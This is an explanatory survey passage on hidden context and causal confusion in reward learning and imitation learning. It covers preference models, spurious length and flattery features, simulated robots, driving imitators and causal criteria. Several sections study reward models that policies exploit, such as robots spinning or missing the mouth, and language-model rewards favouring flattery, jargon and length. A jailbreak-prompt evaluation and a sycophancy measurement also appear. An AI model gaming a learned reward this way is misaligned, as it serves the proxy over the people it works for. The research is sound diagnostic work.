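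Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects evaluators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be a fact about the situation, the identity of the evaluator, the instructions the evaluator was following or a passing error of judgement. Write $u(a,z)$ for the value of option $a$ when the hidden context is $z$. In their model, evaluators always choose the better option given $z$, so the chance that they choose $a$ over $b$ is

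$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\big[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big],$$

with ties split evenly. In the painkiller example this gives 60% for A instead of 57%, and a fitted advantage of 0.41.

The *Borda count* is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below it. The equivalent here is an option's average chance of winning a comparison,

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b),$$

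where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options. Siththaranjan and his co-authors prove that the learned reward $\hat u$ ranks options by this count: $\hat u(a) > \hat u(b)$ if and only if $BC(a) > BC(b)$. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal number for every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

The proof rests on a property of the best fit, which is that each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Leaving out a small regularisation term,

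$$\sum_{c} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c)\big) = \sum_{c} p(a,c) = |\mathcal{A}|\, BC(a).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every option, so an option with a higher score has a higher Borda count.

The learned ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose developers add answer C, which recommends only rest. Patients without kidney disease do best with A, then B, then C, while patients with the disease do best with B, then C, then A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is higher. The fitted reward is now higher for B, even though the evaluators' preferences between A and B have not changed.

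The learned ranking does match the ranking by average value if the hidden context shifts each option's value by an independent random amount from the same distribution, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. Kidney disease breaks this condition because it affects A far more than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context. In the painkiller example, if A were worse by only 1 for patients with kidney disease, evaluators who never make mistakes would make exactly the same choices as before, but A's average advantage would be 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4.

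The paper's example is a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but very harmful to those who need it. Ranking answers by their average value to users would keep the information in, but it would give the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences. Because comparisons work like votes, evaluators can also sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

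### Detecting that something is missing

The paper's remedy is to learn a range of possible values for each option instead of one score. One version learns a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and predicts that people will choose $a$ over $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Options whose value depends heavily on the hidden context get a large $s(a)$. A summary figure, $r^2$, estimates the share of all variation in value that the visible inputs explain.

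Siththaranjan and his co-authors tested this on a dataset in which some evaluators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion an evaluator had used. The $r^2$ was 0.53 on the combined data, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, so the method detected the missing variable.

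The researchers then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts. The two new models made this error for 30.5% and 32.1% of prompts when they ranked answers by average value, but for only 20.3% and 13.4% when they ranked each answer by a value near the bottom of its range (the 1st percentile). With the low-value ranking, their accuracy at judging helpfulness was about 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

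This method can indicate that a variable is missing, but not which one. Pessimistic scoring suits the painkiller example, where the hidden variable makes one answer dangerous for some patients. It works poorly when the hidden variable makes an answer extremely valuable to a few people, because a low percentile doesn't reflect the best outcomes.

### What evidence about the hidden variable can fix

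The conversation may contain evidence about kidney disease, such as the patient's age, even if it never mentions the diagnosis. Let $q$ be the probability of kidney disease given everything the reward model receives. A is better on average if 3(1 − $q$) − 10$q$ is positive, which happens when $q$ is below 23%. With β = 1, the fitted reward favours A whenever $q$ is below 48%, so it ranks the answers wrongly only when $q$ is between 23% and 48%. Evidence that moves a patient's $q$ out of that range corrects the ranking.

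Zolnouri and Cayci's belief-based rewards use evidence in this way to average the reward over possible states. In their theorem, the error bound after $N$ comparisons has one part proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, which more feedback can reduce, and another proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how inaccurate the beliefs are. Once $N$ reaches the order of $1/\varepsilon$, better beliefs help more than further comparisons.

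However, the theorem assumes that people's choices depend on the same average reward, which isn't true of evaluators who have read the chart. At $q$ = 40% the average advantage of A is −2.2, so the theory predicts that evaluators will choose A in 10% of comparisons, but they choose it in 57%.

A better model of these evaluators would average their choice probabilities instead of the rewards. If A's advantage is $x$ without kidney disease and $y$ with it, then

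$$P(A \succ B) = (1-q)\,\sigma(x) + q\,\sigma(y).$$

Two groups of patients with different known values of $q$ give two equations that can be solved for $x$ and $y$. Estimating $y = -10$ accurately would take a great deal of data, because evaluators choose A for a patient with kidney disease only about once in 22,000 comparisons. But the chatbot doesn't need an accurate estimate to choose the better answer. At $q$ = 40%, B is better whenever $y$ is below −4.5, so it is enough to establish that evaluators choose A for patients with kidney disease less than about 1% of the time.

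### Hidden states of mind

The missing variable can also be the evaluator's mental state. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models a reader whose mood, or confidence that a text is making sense, changes while reading. The reward at step $h$ is $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$, where $s_h$ is the text so far, $a_h$ is the next word and $u_h$ is the reader's internal state, which can depend on everything that came before, including earlier moods.

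The agent never observes $u_h$, so it can't learn how one mood leads to the next. It can instead use the probability of each mood given the visible history, and Kausik and his co-authors prove that this leaves every policy's average value unchanged. Learning from comparisons is harder. They show that a naive way of adapting methods designed for ratings never brings the average loss per comparison down to zero, and they construct a conversion that does.

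They also recommend asking for feedback partway through a task, and give the example of a combination lock whose dial clicks at each digit only if every digit so far is right. With four digits and ten options for each, opening the lock may take 10,000 attempts if the only feedback is whether it opens, but at most 40 with reliable clicks.

Kausik and colleagues count the reader's mood as part of what the agent should satisfy. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) instead treat some influences on evaluators as errors. They use a language model to identify comparisons that probably reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β for those comparisons so that they count for less. We can't tell from the recorded choices which treatment is right. For example, a reader's impatience with a long answer might be a bias or a good reason to write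 a shorter one.

### How a visible correlate takes the credit

A reward model's inputs often include a feature that correlates with the hidden cause of the evaluators' choices but didn't itself influence them. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a preference that depends only on an answer's content. The reward model receives a noisy measurement of the content and an exact measurement of the length, and it learns to reward length.

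A short calculation shows how much. Suppose content $C$ and length $L$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of ρ, and people's preference is $2C$ plus random noise. The model receives $L$ and $C + \delta$, where $\delta$ is an independent measurement error with variance $s^2$. A least-squares fit gives length the weight

$$w_L = \frac{2\rho s^2}{1 + s^2 - \rho^2}.$$

If the model measures content perfectly, $s^2$ is zero and so is the weight on length. With ρ = 0.5 and $s^2$ = 1, length gets a weight of 0.57 and measured content 0.86. If the content measurement is pure noise, the weight on length rises to 1.

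These weights give the best available predictions on data like the training data, so a test set from the same source won't reveal a problem. The problem appears when an agent learns to change length without changing the content. Each extra unit of length then raises the learned reward by 0.57.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied this failure with simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

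Each task had a known true reward, so the experimenters could generate preferences without human evaluators. They trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, which produced trajectories of very different quality. They labelled the better trajectory in every pair, for a total of 52,326 comparisons from 324 trajectories. They then fitted a neural network reward to the comparisons and trained a new policy on it for a million steps.

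| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The reward models in this experiment received every input that the true reward depends on. They also scored the policies in the third column higher than those in the fourth, so reinforcement learning had worked and the problem was the learned reward.

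The Reacher arm learned to fold up and spin because high speed correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. The Feeding robot learned to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. In almost every training trajectory, the spoon approached from the front, where moving toward the back of the head also brought it closer to the mouth, so the reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth.

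More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 0.06 with 780 comparisons to 0.60 with 52,326. Success rose only from 0.04 to 0.10 in Reacher and stayed near zero in Itch Scratching. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and speeds greatly improved Reacher but not Feeding, where the true reward uses the misleading input. The failure persisted when Tien and his co-authors ran 50 rounds in which they added comparisons involving the latest policy's own behaviour. But in a running task whose reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the two larger datasets produced a learned reward that roughly agreed with the true one.

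Chance can decide which explanation a reward model learns. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a grid world in which the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent in the training data always walks straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti ran each method five times per task, and the methods differed mainly in how often the learned reward targeted the wrong goal.

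Their remedy is to ask people about the trajectories that should reduce the model's uncertainty most, and to sort these trajectories into a single ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. However, the gains were small in two of the six tasks, and there were only five runs. These questions help when the reward model receives both the real cause and the correlate as inputs. Without the real cause, the answers can only show that the correlate is unreliable.

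### Why the reward needs to see the food

In the Feeding task, Tien and his co-authors hid the food from the reward model to test the effect of a missing causal input. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon close to the person's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward without seeing the food still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The paper doesn't explain why the success rate with full information was 97.3% here and 60.3% in the main experiment, but the drop is large from either starting point.

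The feeding policy can learn without sensing the food. It only needs a routine that usually works, such as moving smoothly and keeping the spoon level, and it can find one by trial and error as long as every spill lowers its reward. The reward must take the food into account, because it has to distinguish a spill from a success even when the spoon moved in much the same way. Similarly, a person can learn to throw darts blindfolded if someone who can see the board calls out the score.

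In theory, the reward model could work without information about the food if it learned the average true reward after every possible sequence of visible movements. But it learned from comparisons, which distort averages, and its training data covered only some movements. When the policy tried new ones, the true reward reflected each spill, while the learned reward was still based on the old correlations. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth. It also put extra weight on a joint angle and two parts of the robot's action, none of which matter.

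On the training data, the distance between the learned and true rewards was 0.165 with the food visible to the reward model and 0.684 without it, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. Developers who work from human feedback can't run this check, because they don't have the true reward. They can still act on the main result by giving the reward model more sensors than the finished robot will have, such as a camera pointed at the food, which might be needed only during training.

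### A feature the network did not learn

In Itch Scratching, the reward model failed even though its inputs contained all the information it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The inputs included the tool's position and force at the current and previous steps. Tien and his co-authors tried adding comparisons, enlarging the networks, using perfect labels and removing the irrelevant inputs, but the resulting policies still couldn't scratch.

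Performance rose sharply when Tien and his co-authors added an input called "scratched", which recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch. This input added no new information, since it could be calculated from the others. In the first section's terms, the variable was in the observations but not in the representation. The researchers suspect that the network settled on simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory, and so never learned a rule that combines several inputs and applies only at certain moments. Their networks were small by current standards, so the result shows that such a feature can be hard to learn from comparisons, not that it is impossible.

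### Spurious features in language-model reward models

A language model's evaluators may check facts or follow an argument, but a reward model can detect length and formatting much more easily than truth. To look for the effects of this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) rewrote answers to add length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, changing as little else as possible. People then compared 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

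The reward models and the human majority preferred different answers in 39.4% of cases. On average, the added features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The training data offer a partial explanation. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, but jargon correlated less with their choices when the rest of the answer stayed the same. We would expect this if jargon had often accompanied something else that people valued. But people liked lists even when the rest of the answer stayed the same, and the reward models' choices largely matched theirs.

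Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it fell most for vagueness and jargon. For lists and flattery, which the models hadn't overvalued, disagreement rose by about four or five percentage points.

Later studies found similar problems and similarly mixed results. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six possible ways to exploit one reward model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language. *BiasReducer* (2026) edited the final layer of five reward models and raised their average scores on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model abandons a correct judgement when the user suggests a wrong answer. Removing an internal direction associated with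 agreement cut this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% for one model on one set of questions, but raised it from 75.6% to 88.7% for another model on mathematics problems.

Removing a misleading feature doesn't supply the missing one, so the reward model may rely on another correlate of it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed this by training a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. One likely reason is that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt, which make answers longer, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

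Developers usually test such a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and his co-authors prove that no score calculated this way can show whether the correction worked, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. They construct four cases with the same test answers, reward model, correction and test scores, which differ only in the language model that developers go on to train. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds but increases a different unwanted feature in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth.

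To distinguish these cases, developers have to optimise against the corrected reward and measure the quality and other features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all of these measurements.

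## When an imitator learns the wrong cause

An agent can also learn from people without a reward model by copying an expert, which is called *imitation learning*. In its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, developers record observations and the expert's actions, then train a network to predict the action from the observation. Many robots and self-driving cars learn this way.

Imitators go wrong in two ways. In the first, an imitator observes both the expert's reason for acting and something that merely correlates with it, and relies on the correlate, much as the reward models of Tien and colleagues did. Trial runs or questions to the expert can often expose the misleading correlate. In the second, the expert acts on something the imitator never observes, and even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough.

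### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives the full view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the network without the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on. Once it controls the car, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so the car has no reason to start braking.

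The light and the driver's braking correlate because both depend on the previous moment:

$$\text{light}_t \;\leftarrow\; (\text{scene}_{t-1},\, \text{braking}_{t-1}) \;\rightarrow\; \text{pedestrian}_t \;\rightarrow\; \text{braking}_t$$

A moment ago, a pedestrian was in the road and the driver was braking. That braking turned on the light, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there. The previous moment is a *confounder*, a common cause of the light and the current braking. The light is a *nuisance variable* because it does not affect the driver's next action.

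The correlation holds while the expert drives, so it also holds in any recordings that developers set aside for testing. It breaks when the imitator drives, because the imitator's own actions determine the light. An experimenter could expose the mistake by switching the light on and off by hand and observing that the expert ignores it. De Haan and his co-authors prove that, under mild assumptions, an imitator can predict the expert's response to such interventions only if it has learned the correct causal graph.

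### Why copying the last action scores so well

Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten bouts of braking, each ten frames long. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking. That happens 20 times, so the policy is right on 98% of the frames. But if it takes over a car that isn't braking, it never brakes.

Giving the network a good view of pedestrians may not help. Suppose the driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is in the road, and the network correctly detects whether one is there in 97% of frames, with its errors scattered at random. Suppose also that in 900 frames the driver wasn't braking a moment earlier, and that the driver starts to brake in ten of them. The network detects a pedestrian in about 9.7 of those ten, and mistakenly in about 26.7 of the other 890. When the network detects a pedestrian and the car isn't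 yet braking, the driver brakes in only 9.7 of 36.4 cases, or 27%, so the most likely action is still not to brake.

The most accurate rule using both inputs is to brake only if the car is already braking and the network detects a pedestrian. This rule is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 97% for braking whenever the network detects a pedestrian, but a car following it would never start to brake. The network would have to recognise pedestrians correctly in more than 98.9% of frames before the most accurate rule was to start braking whenever the network detects a pedestrian.

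The numbers change if the imitator drives and the expert labels each frame with the right action, as in DAgger, a standard method. Suppose pedestrians are again in the road for 100 frames out of 1,000, and the imitator never brakes. The network detects a pedestrian in 97 frames where the expert would brake and 27 where the expert would not. Braking is right in 78% of those frames, or 67% if we combine the new data with the old, so a network trained on both sets learns to brake when it detects a pedestrian.

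### More information, worse performance

de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the "confounded" version of each task, the imitator also received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol printed on the game screen. In the "original" version it received random noise in place of the number, or the unaltered screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, and all the policies predicted the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly.

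Policies trained on the original version approached the expert's performance as they were given more demonstrations. Those trained on the confounded version needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted held-out actions better than the original policy but played worse.

The researchers had planted the misleading input in these tasks. For a more natural example, they reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game GTA V, some with a history of the car's own positions and some without.

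| | Validation perplexity (lower is better) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often. The collision counts varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55. We would expect these results if the network had learned to continue its previous motion, but they don't rule out other explanations, such as overfitting to a larger input.

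### Searching for the right cause

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. If the observation has $n$ parts, each part either is or isn't a cause of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ candidate graphs. The first stage trains a single network to act under all of them. For each training example, the algorithm draws a random list $G$ of ones and zeros, replaces the parts marked zero with blanks, and gives the network both the result and the list:

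$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X \odot G,\; G]\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, developers can set $G$ to "use the pedestrian, ignore the light" and get the policy that fits that hypothesis.

The second stage chooses among the candidates, either by asking the expert or by trying them out. To ask the expert, the algorithm runs a mixture of the candidates, finds the situations in which they disagree most, and asks what the expert would do there. It then chooses the candidates that best predict the answers. To try them out, the algorithm runs different candidates and favours those that earn the highest total reward. With 30 parts there are over a billion candidates, so the algorithm gives each part a score and mostly tries combinations of high-scoring parts. After each trial it re-estimates the scores by linear regression, so a run that uses the brake light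 and ends in a crash lowers the light's score.

In the two control tasks, trial runs identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Questions to the expert also identified them, and DAgger needed far more questions to match the resulting policies, hundreds in one task and tens of thousands in the other. In the Atari games, questions to the expert didn't work, but trial runs greatly improved the confounded policies and, in two of the three games, made them as good as policies that had never received the misleading symbol.

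In driving, a trial run of a wrong hypothesis can cause a real crash. Trial runs also require a reward signal, and many developers use imitation to avoid needing one. The method works best when causes and nuisance variables are in separate parts of the input. When the researchers mixed the two in each input number of one control task, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions.

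The search can only switch features off, so if none of the $n$ parts encodes the pedestrian, all $2^n$ candidates are wrong. The same limit applies when people mark the relevant features, as in CIVIL (described in a later section), unless the marking also changes what the network encodes.

### Evidence from current robots and cars

Large pretrained models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0, a large pretrained model for controlling robots, to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. The model received camera images and the position of the robot's arm. The researchers then changed the table's height.

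| Input to the model | 72 cm | 80 cm (training) | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and arm position | 0/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| Cameras and arm position, corrected for table height | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Cameras only | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Wider-angle cameras only | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

The correction shifted the reported arm position by the change in table height. Since that alone restored perfect performance, the model must have been relying on the arm's absolute position, which in training always matched the pen's position. Removing an input is safe only if the remaining inputs are enough for the task. Here they were, because the cameras showed what the robot needed and its actions were movements relative to its current position.

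A robot can also learn to rely on the background. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book was stacked on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually came with a white background. The policy learned this association, and rebalancing the demonstrations gave a success rate of 84% on white backgrounds. A rival method that compared failed states with successful ones appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause of failure, even though the robot needed to use the stacked book to choose the right pull. *CofactVLA* (2026) reports that a later model, π0.5, completed a task on the usual background but failed on an unfamiliar checked one. This is weaker evidence, because an unfamiliar image can make a network fail even if it hasn't learned a false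 cause.

Driving systems can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and its route, according to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026). Tests on recorded drives reward a system for continuing its current motion. Systems that do well on such tests often do much worse when they control the car, and *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes this gap to causal confusion. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a planner that withholds the car's motion from one branch of the network, so that this branch has to plan from the surroundings.

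The evidence on memory is more mixed. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a robot's previous action predicts its next one. Older policies, which output a single best action, were more predictable from their previous action than the human demonstrators were, so they were copying themselves. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, had the opposite problem, with actions that depended on earlier ones about 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators' did.

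Diffusion policies can still make mistakes in using their history. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot enter a seven-digit password, which required it to track how many buttons it had pressed. When they trained the network to predict this number explicitly, its predictions improved on new expert demonstrations. But on the robot's own runs, prediction accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The robot's mistakes produced histories unlike any in the demonstrations, and the extra training had tied the count more closely to the expert's histories. Mark and colleagues instead gave the policy only a few key frames, such as the moments when it pressed a button. On real robots, this approach had success rates 70% higher than the best alternative.

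For *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories often work well with enough data and a suitable network. They suspect that a poor choice of architecture caused some earlier failures, and note that nobody has rigorously tested how much causal confusion affects diffusion policies. An imitator can therefore succeed with a long history, but the history contains more correlates that the network could rely on instead of the real cause, and ruling them out takes more data.

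### When the expert knows something the imitator doesn't

In the examples so far, the imitator had the right information but used the wrong part of it. An imitator can also lack information that the demonstrator had. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a car that learns from drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings capture positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers use.

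In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the drivers always earn a reward of 1, but an imitator that reproduces their behaviour perfectly earns an average of 0.5. To anyone who can't see the tail light, a driver's choice looks like a coin flip. The imitator therefore learns to choose at random, regardless of the tail light. A test on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the imitator chooses each action exactly as often as the drivers do in every situation it can distinguish.

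Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy that matches it in every environment with a given causal graph. They give a test for this, called the π-backdoor criterion, where $X$ is the action and $Y$ is the reward:

1. Delete the arrows that lead out of $X$. The paths that remain between $X$ and $Y$ are correlations that the action doesn't cause.
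2. Look for a set $Z$ of variables, all available to the imitator when it acts, that blocks every remaining path.
3. If such a set exists, copy the expert's choices given $Z$, so that $\pi(x \mid z) = P(x \mid z)$. If none exists, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert.

Knowing a variable usually blocks a path that runs through it. The exception is a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it along the path. A collider blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is used as an input.

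*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) applies the test to a driver who hears a horn that the imitator can't. The variables $F$, $B$ and $S$ indicate whether there is a car in front, behind and to the side, each with even odds. The horn $H$ sounds if the number of cars is odd, and the driver acts on the horn. The reward is 1 if the action matches the horn and 0 otherwise.

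| Path between action and reward | Cameras on all sides | No side cameras |
|---|---|---|
| $X \leftarrow H \leftarrow F \rightarrow Y$ | $F$ blocks it | $F$ blocks it |
| $X \leftarrow H \leftarrow B \rightarrow Y$ | $B$ blocks it | $B$ blocks it |
| $X \leftarrow H \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$ | $S$ blocks it | Open |
| Best average reward for the imitator | 1 | 0.5 |

With cameras on all sides, the imitator doesn't need to hear the horn, because it can work out from the traffic whether the horn is sounding. Without side cameras, it can't see whether there is a car to the side. The car is equally likely to be there or not, and its presence alone determines whether the total is odd, so the imitator is right half the time whatever it does. This case is extreme, and a missing side camera would matter less in most traffic. But the test requires guaranteed success, so the imitator fails if there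 is even one bad case.

The criterion can also require an imitator to ignore something it can see. In another motorway experiment, the recordings include whether a car on the left brakes. This braking is a collider because it depends on both the weather and an unseen tail light. The tail light also affects the driver's action, and the weather also affects the reward. If the left car brakes in good weather, the tail light is more likely to be the reason, so using the braking as an input links the driver's action to the weather. The imitator's distribution of rewards differed from the expert's by 0.002 when it ignored the left car and by 0.294 when it used every visible variable.

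Imitation is sometimes possible even when a problem fails the test, because the test uses only the graph and not the recorded frequencies. If the action affects the reward only through some recorded result, the imitator may be able to find a policy that produces this result as often as the expert did, even if it can't explain the expert's choices.

### Many decisions in a row

A driver makes many decisions, and a later one can make up for an earlier mistake. Kumor and colleagues extend the criterion to sequences by starting with the last action and working backwards, assuming at each step that the imitator already controls all later actions. In one example, the information needed for the first action arrives too late, but the second action can use it and make the first irrelevant. They simulated 10,000 random environments with this example's causal graph. The average gap from the expert's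 performance was 0.04% for an imitator that used the inputs their criterion selected and 0.26% for one that used everything it could observe.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the idea to tasks with a thousand or more steps. In one task, a four-legged robot must cross a maze in a wind that nobody records. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. An imitator that uses it might learn to turn right when the compass points east, which works only for the wind in the demonstrations. The criterion excludes the compass. Applying the criterion to a thousand steps at once would be impractical, so the method assumes that hidden influences last only a few steps, solves the problem for a short window and reuses the answer throughout.

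They combined this choice of inputs with behavioural cloning and with two methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, that also let the imitator practise in the environment. At test time, the hidden conditions differed from those in the demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Task | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Causal cloning | Ordinary cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
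| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.3 | 77.9 | 0.0 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9 | 45.0 | 58.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 24.7 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

Without the causal choice of inputs, SQIL and IQ-Learn succeeded at most 2.4% of the time. During training, when the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, they had done about as well as the causal versions and sometimes better, so the failure was not visible then. We can conclude little from the large humanoid maze, because even the expert rarely finished it.

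These results depend on knowing the causal graph, which the researchers supplied. They also designed the test so that the compass, which their method excludes, became misleading. Excluding the compass doesn't tell the robot which way it is facing. Strictly, the criterion fails in this task, and the causal policies succeed by approximating the expert from the robot's position, joint angles and speeds.

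### Working out what the expert knew

The expert's earlier actions can reveal some of what the expert knew. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use this idea when the data also contain disturbances that the expert didn't know about. In their airline pricing example, experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that isn't in the records. Actual prices also move with operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margins. An imitator should infer the season from past prices but shouldn't copy the effect of the costs.

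Write $s_t$ for the recorded state, $u_t$ for what only the expert knows and $\varepsilon_t$ for the disturbance, which averages zero. The recorded action is

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The imitator's best target is the average of the expert's intended action given the history $h_t$, or $\pi_h(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\pi_E(s_t,u_t) \mid h_t]$. Behavioural cloning instead learns

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t \mid h_t].$$

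The last term isn't zero, because the same disturbance also affected recent states. But if disturbances fade within $k$ steps, the history up to $k$ steps ago is unrelated to the current one. The right policy therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

Economists call the older history an *instrumental variable*. The algorithm first learns to generate the most recent $k$ steps from the older history. It then fits a policy to these generated histories, which no longer contain the actual disturbance.

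Shao and colleagues tested the method on simulated ticket pricing and three simulated robots, and it outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. In the pricing task, behavioural cloning did little better than random, even with access to the history. When disturbances lasted 20 steps, the new method lost most of its advantage over one that ignores the season, because prices from 20 steps ago give little information about the current season.

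They also prove a limit on how far the imitator's total reward can fall below the expert's over $T$ steps:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi_h) \;\le\; T^2\,(c\,e\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

Here $e$ is the error in fitting the equation above, $\nu$ grows as the older history becomes less informative about the recent history, and $c$ depends on the type of disturbance. The last term, $\delta$, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. More demonstrations can reduce $e$ but not $\delta$. For example, $\delta$ stays large if a horn warns a driver about a car that no earlier observation could have revealed.

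The method requires disturbances that simply add to the action, and someone has to supply $k$, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit fields such as healthcare, where hidden influences often aren't additive.

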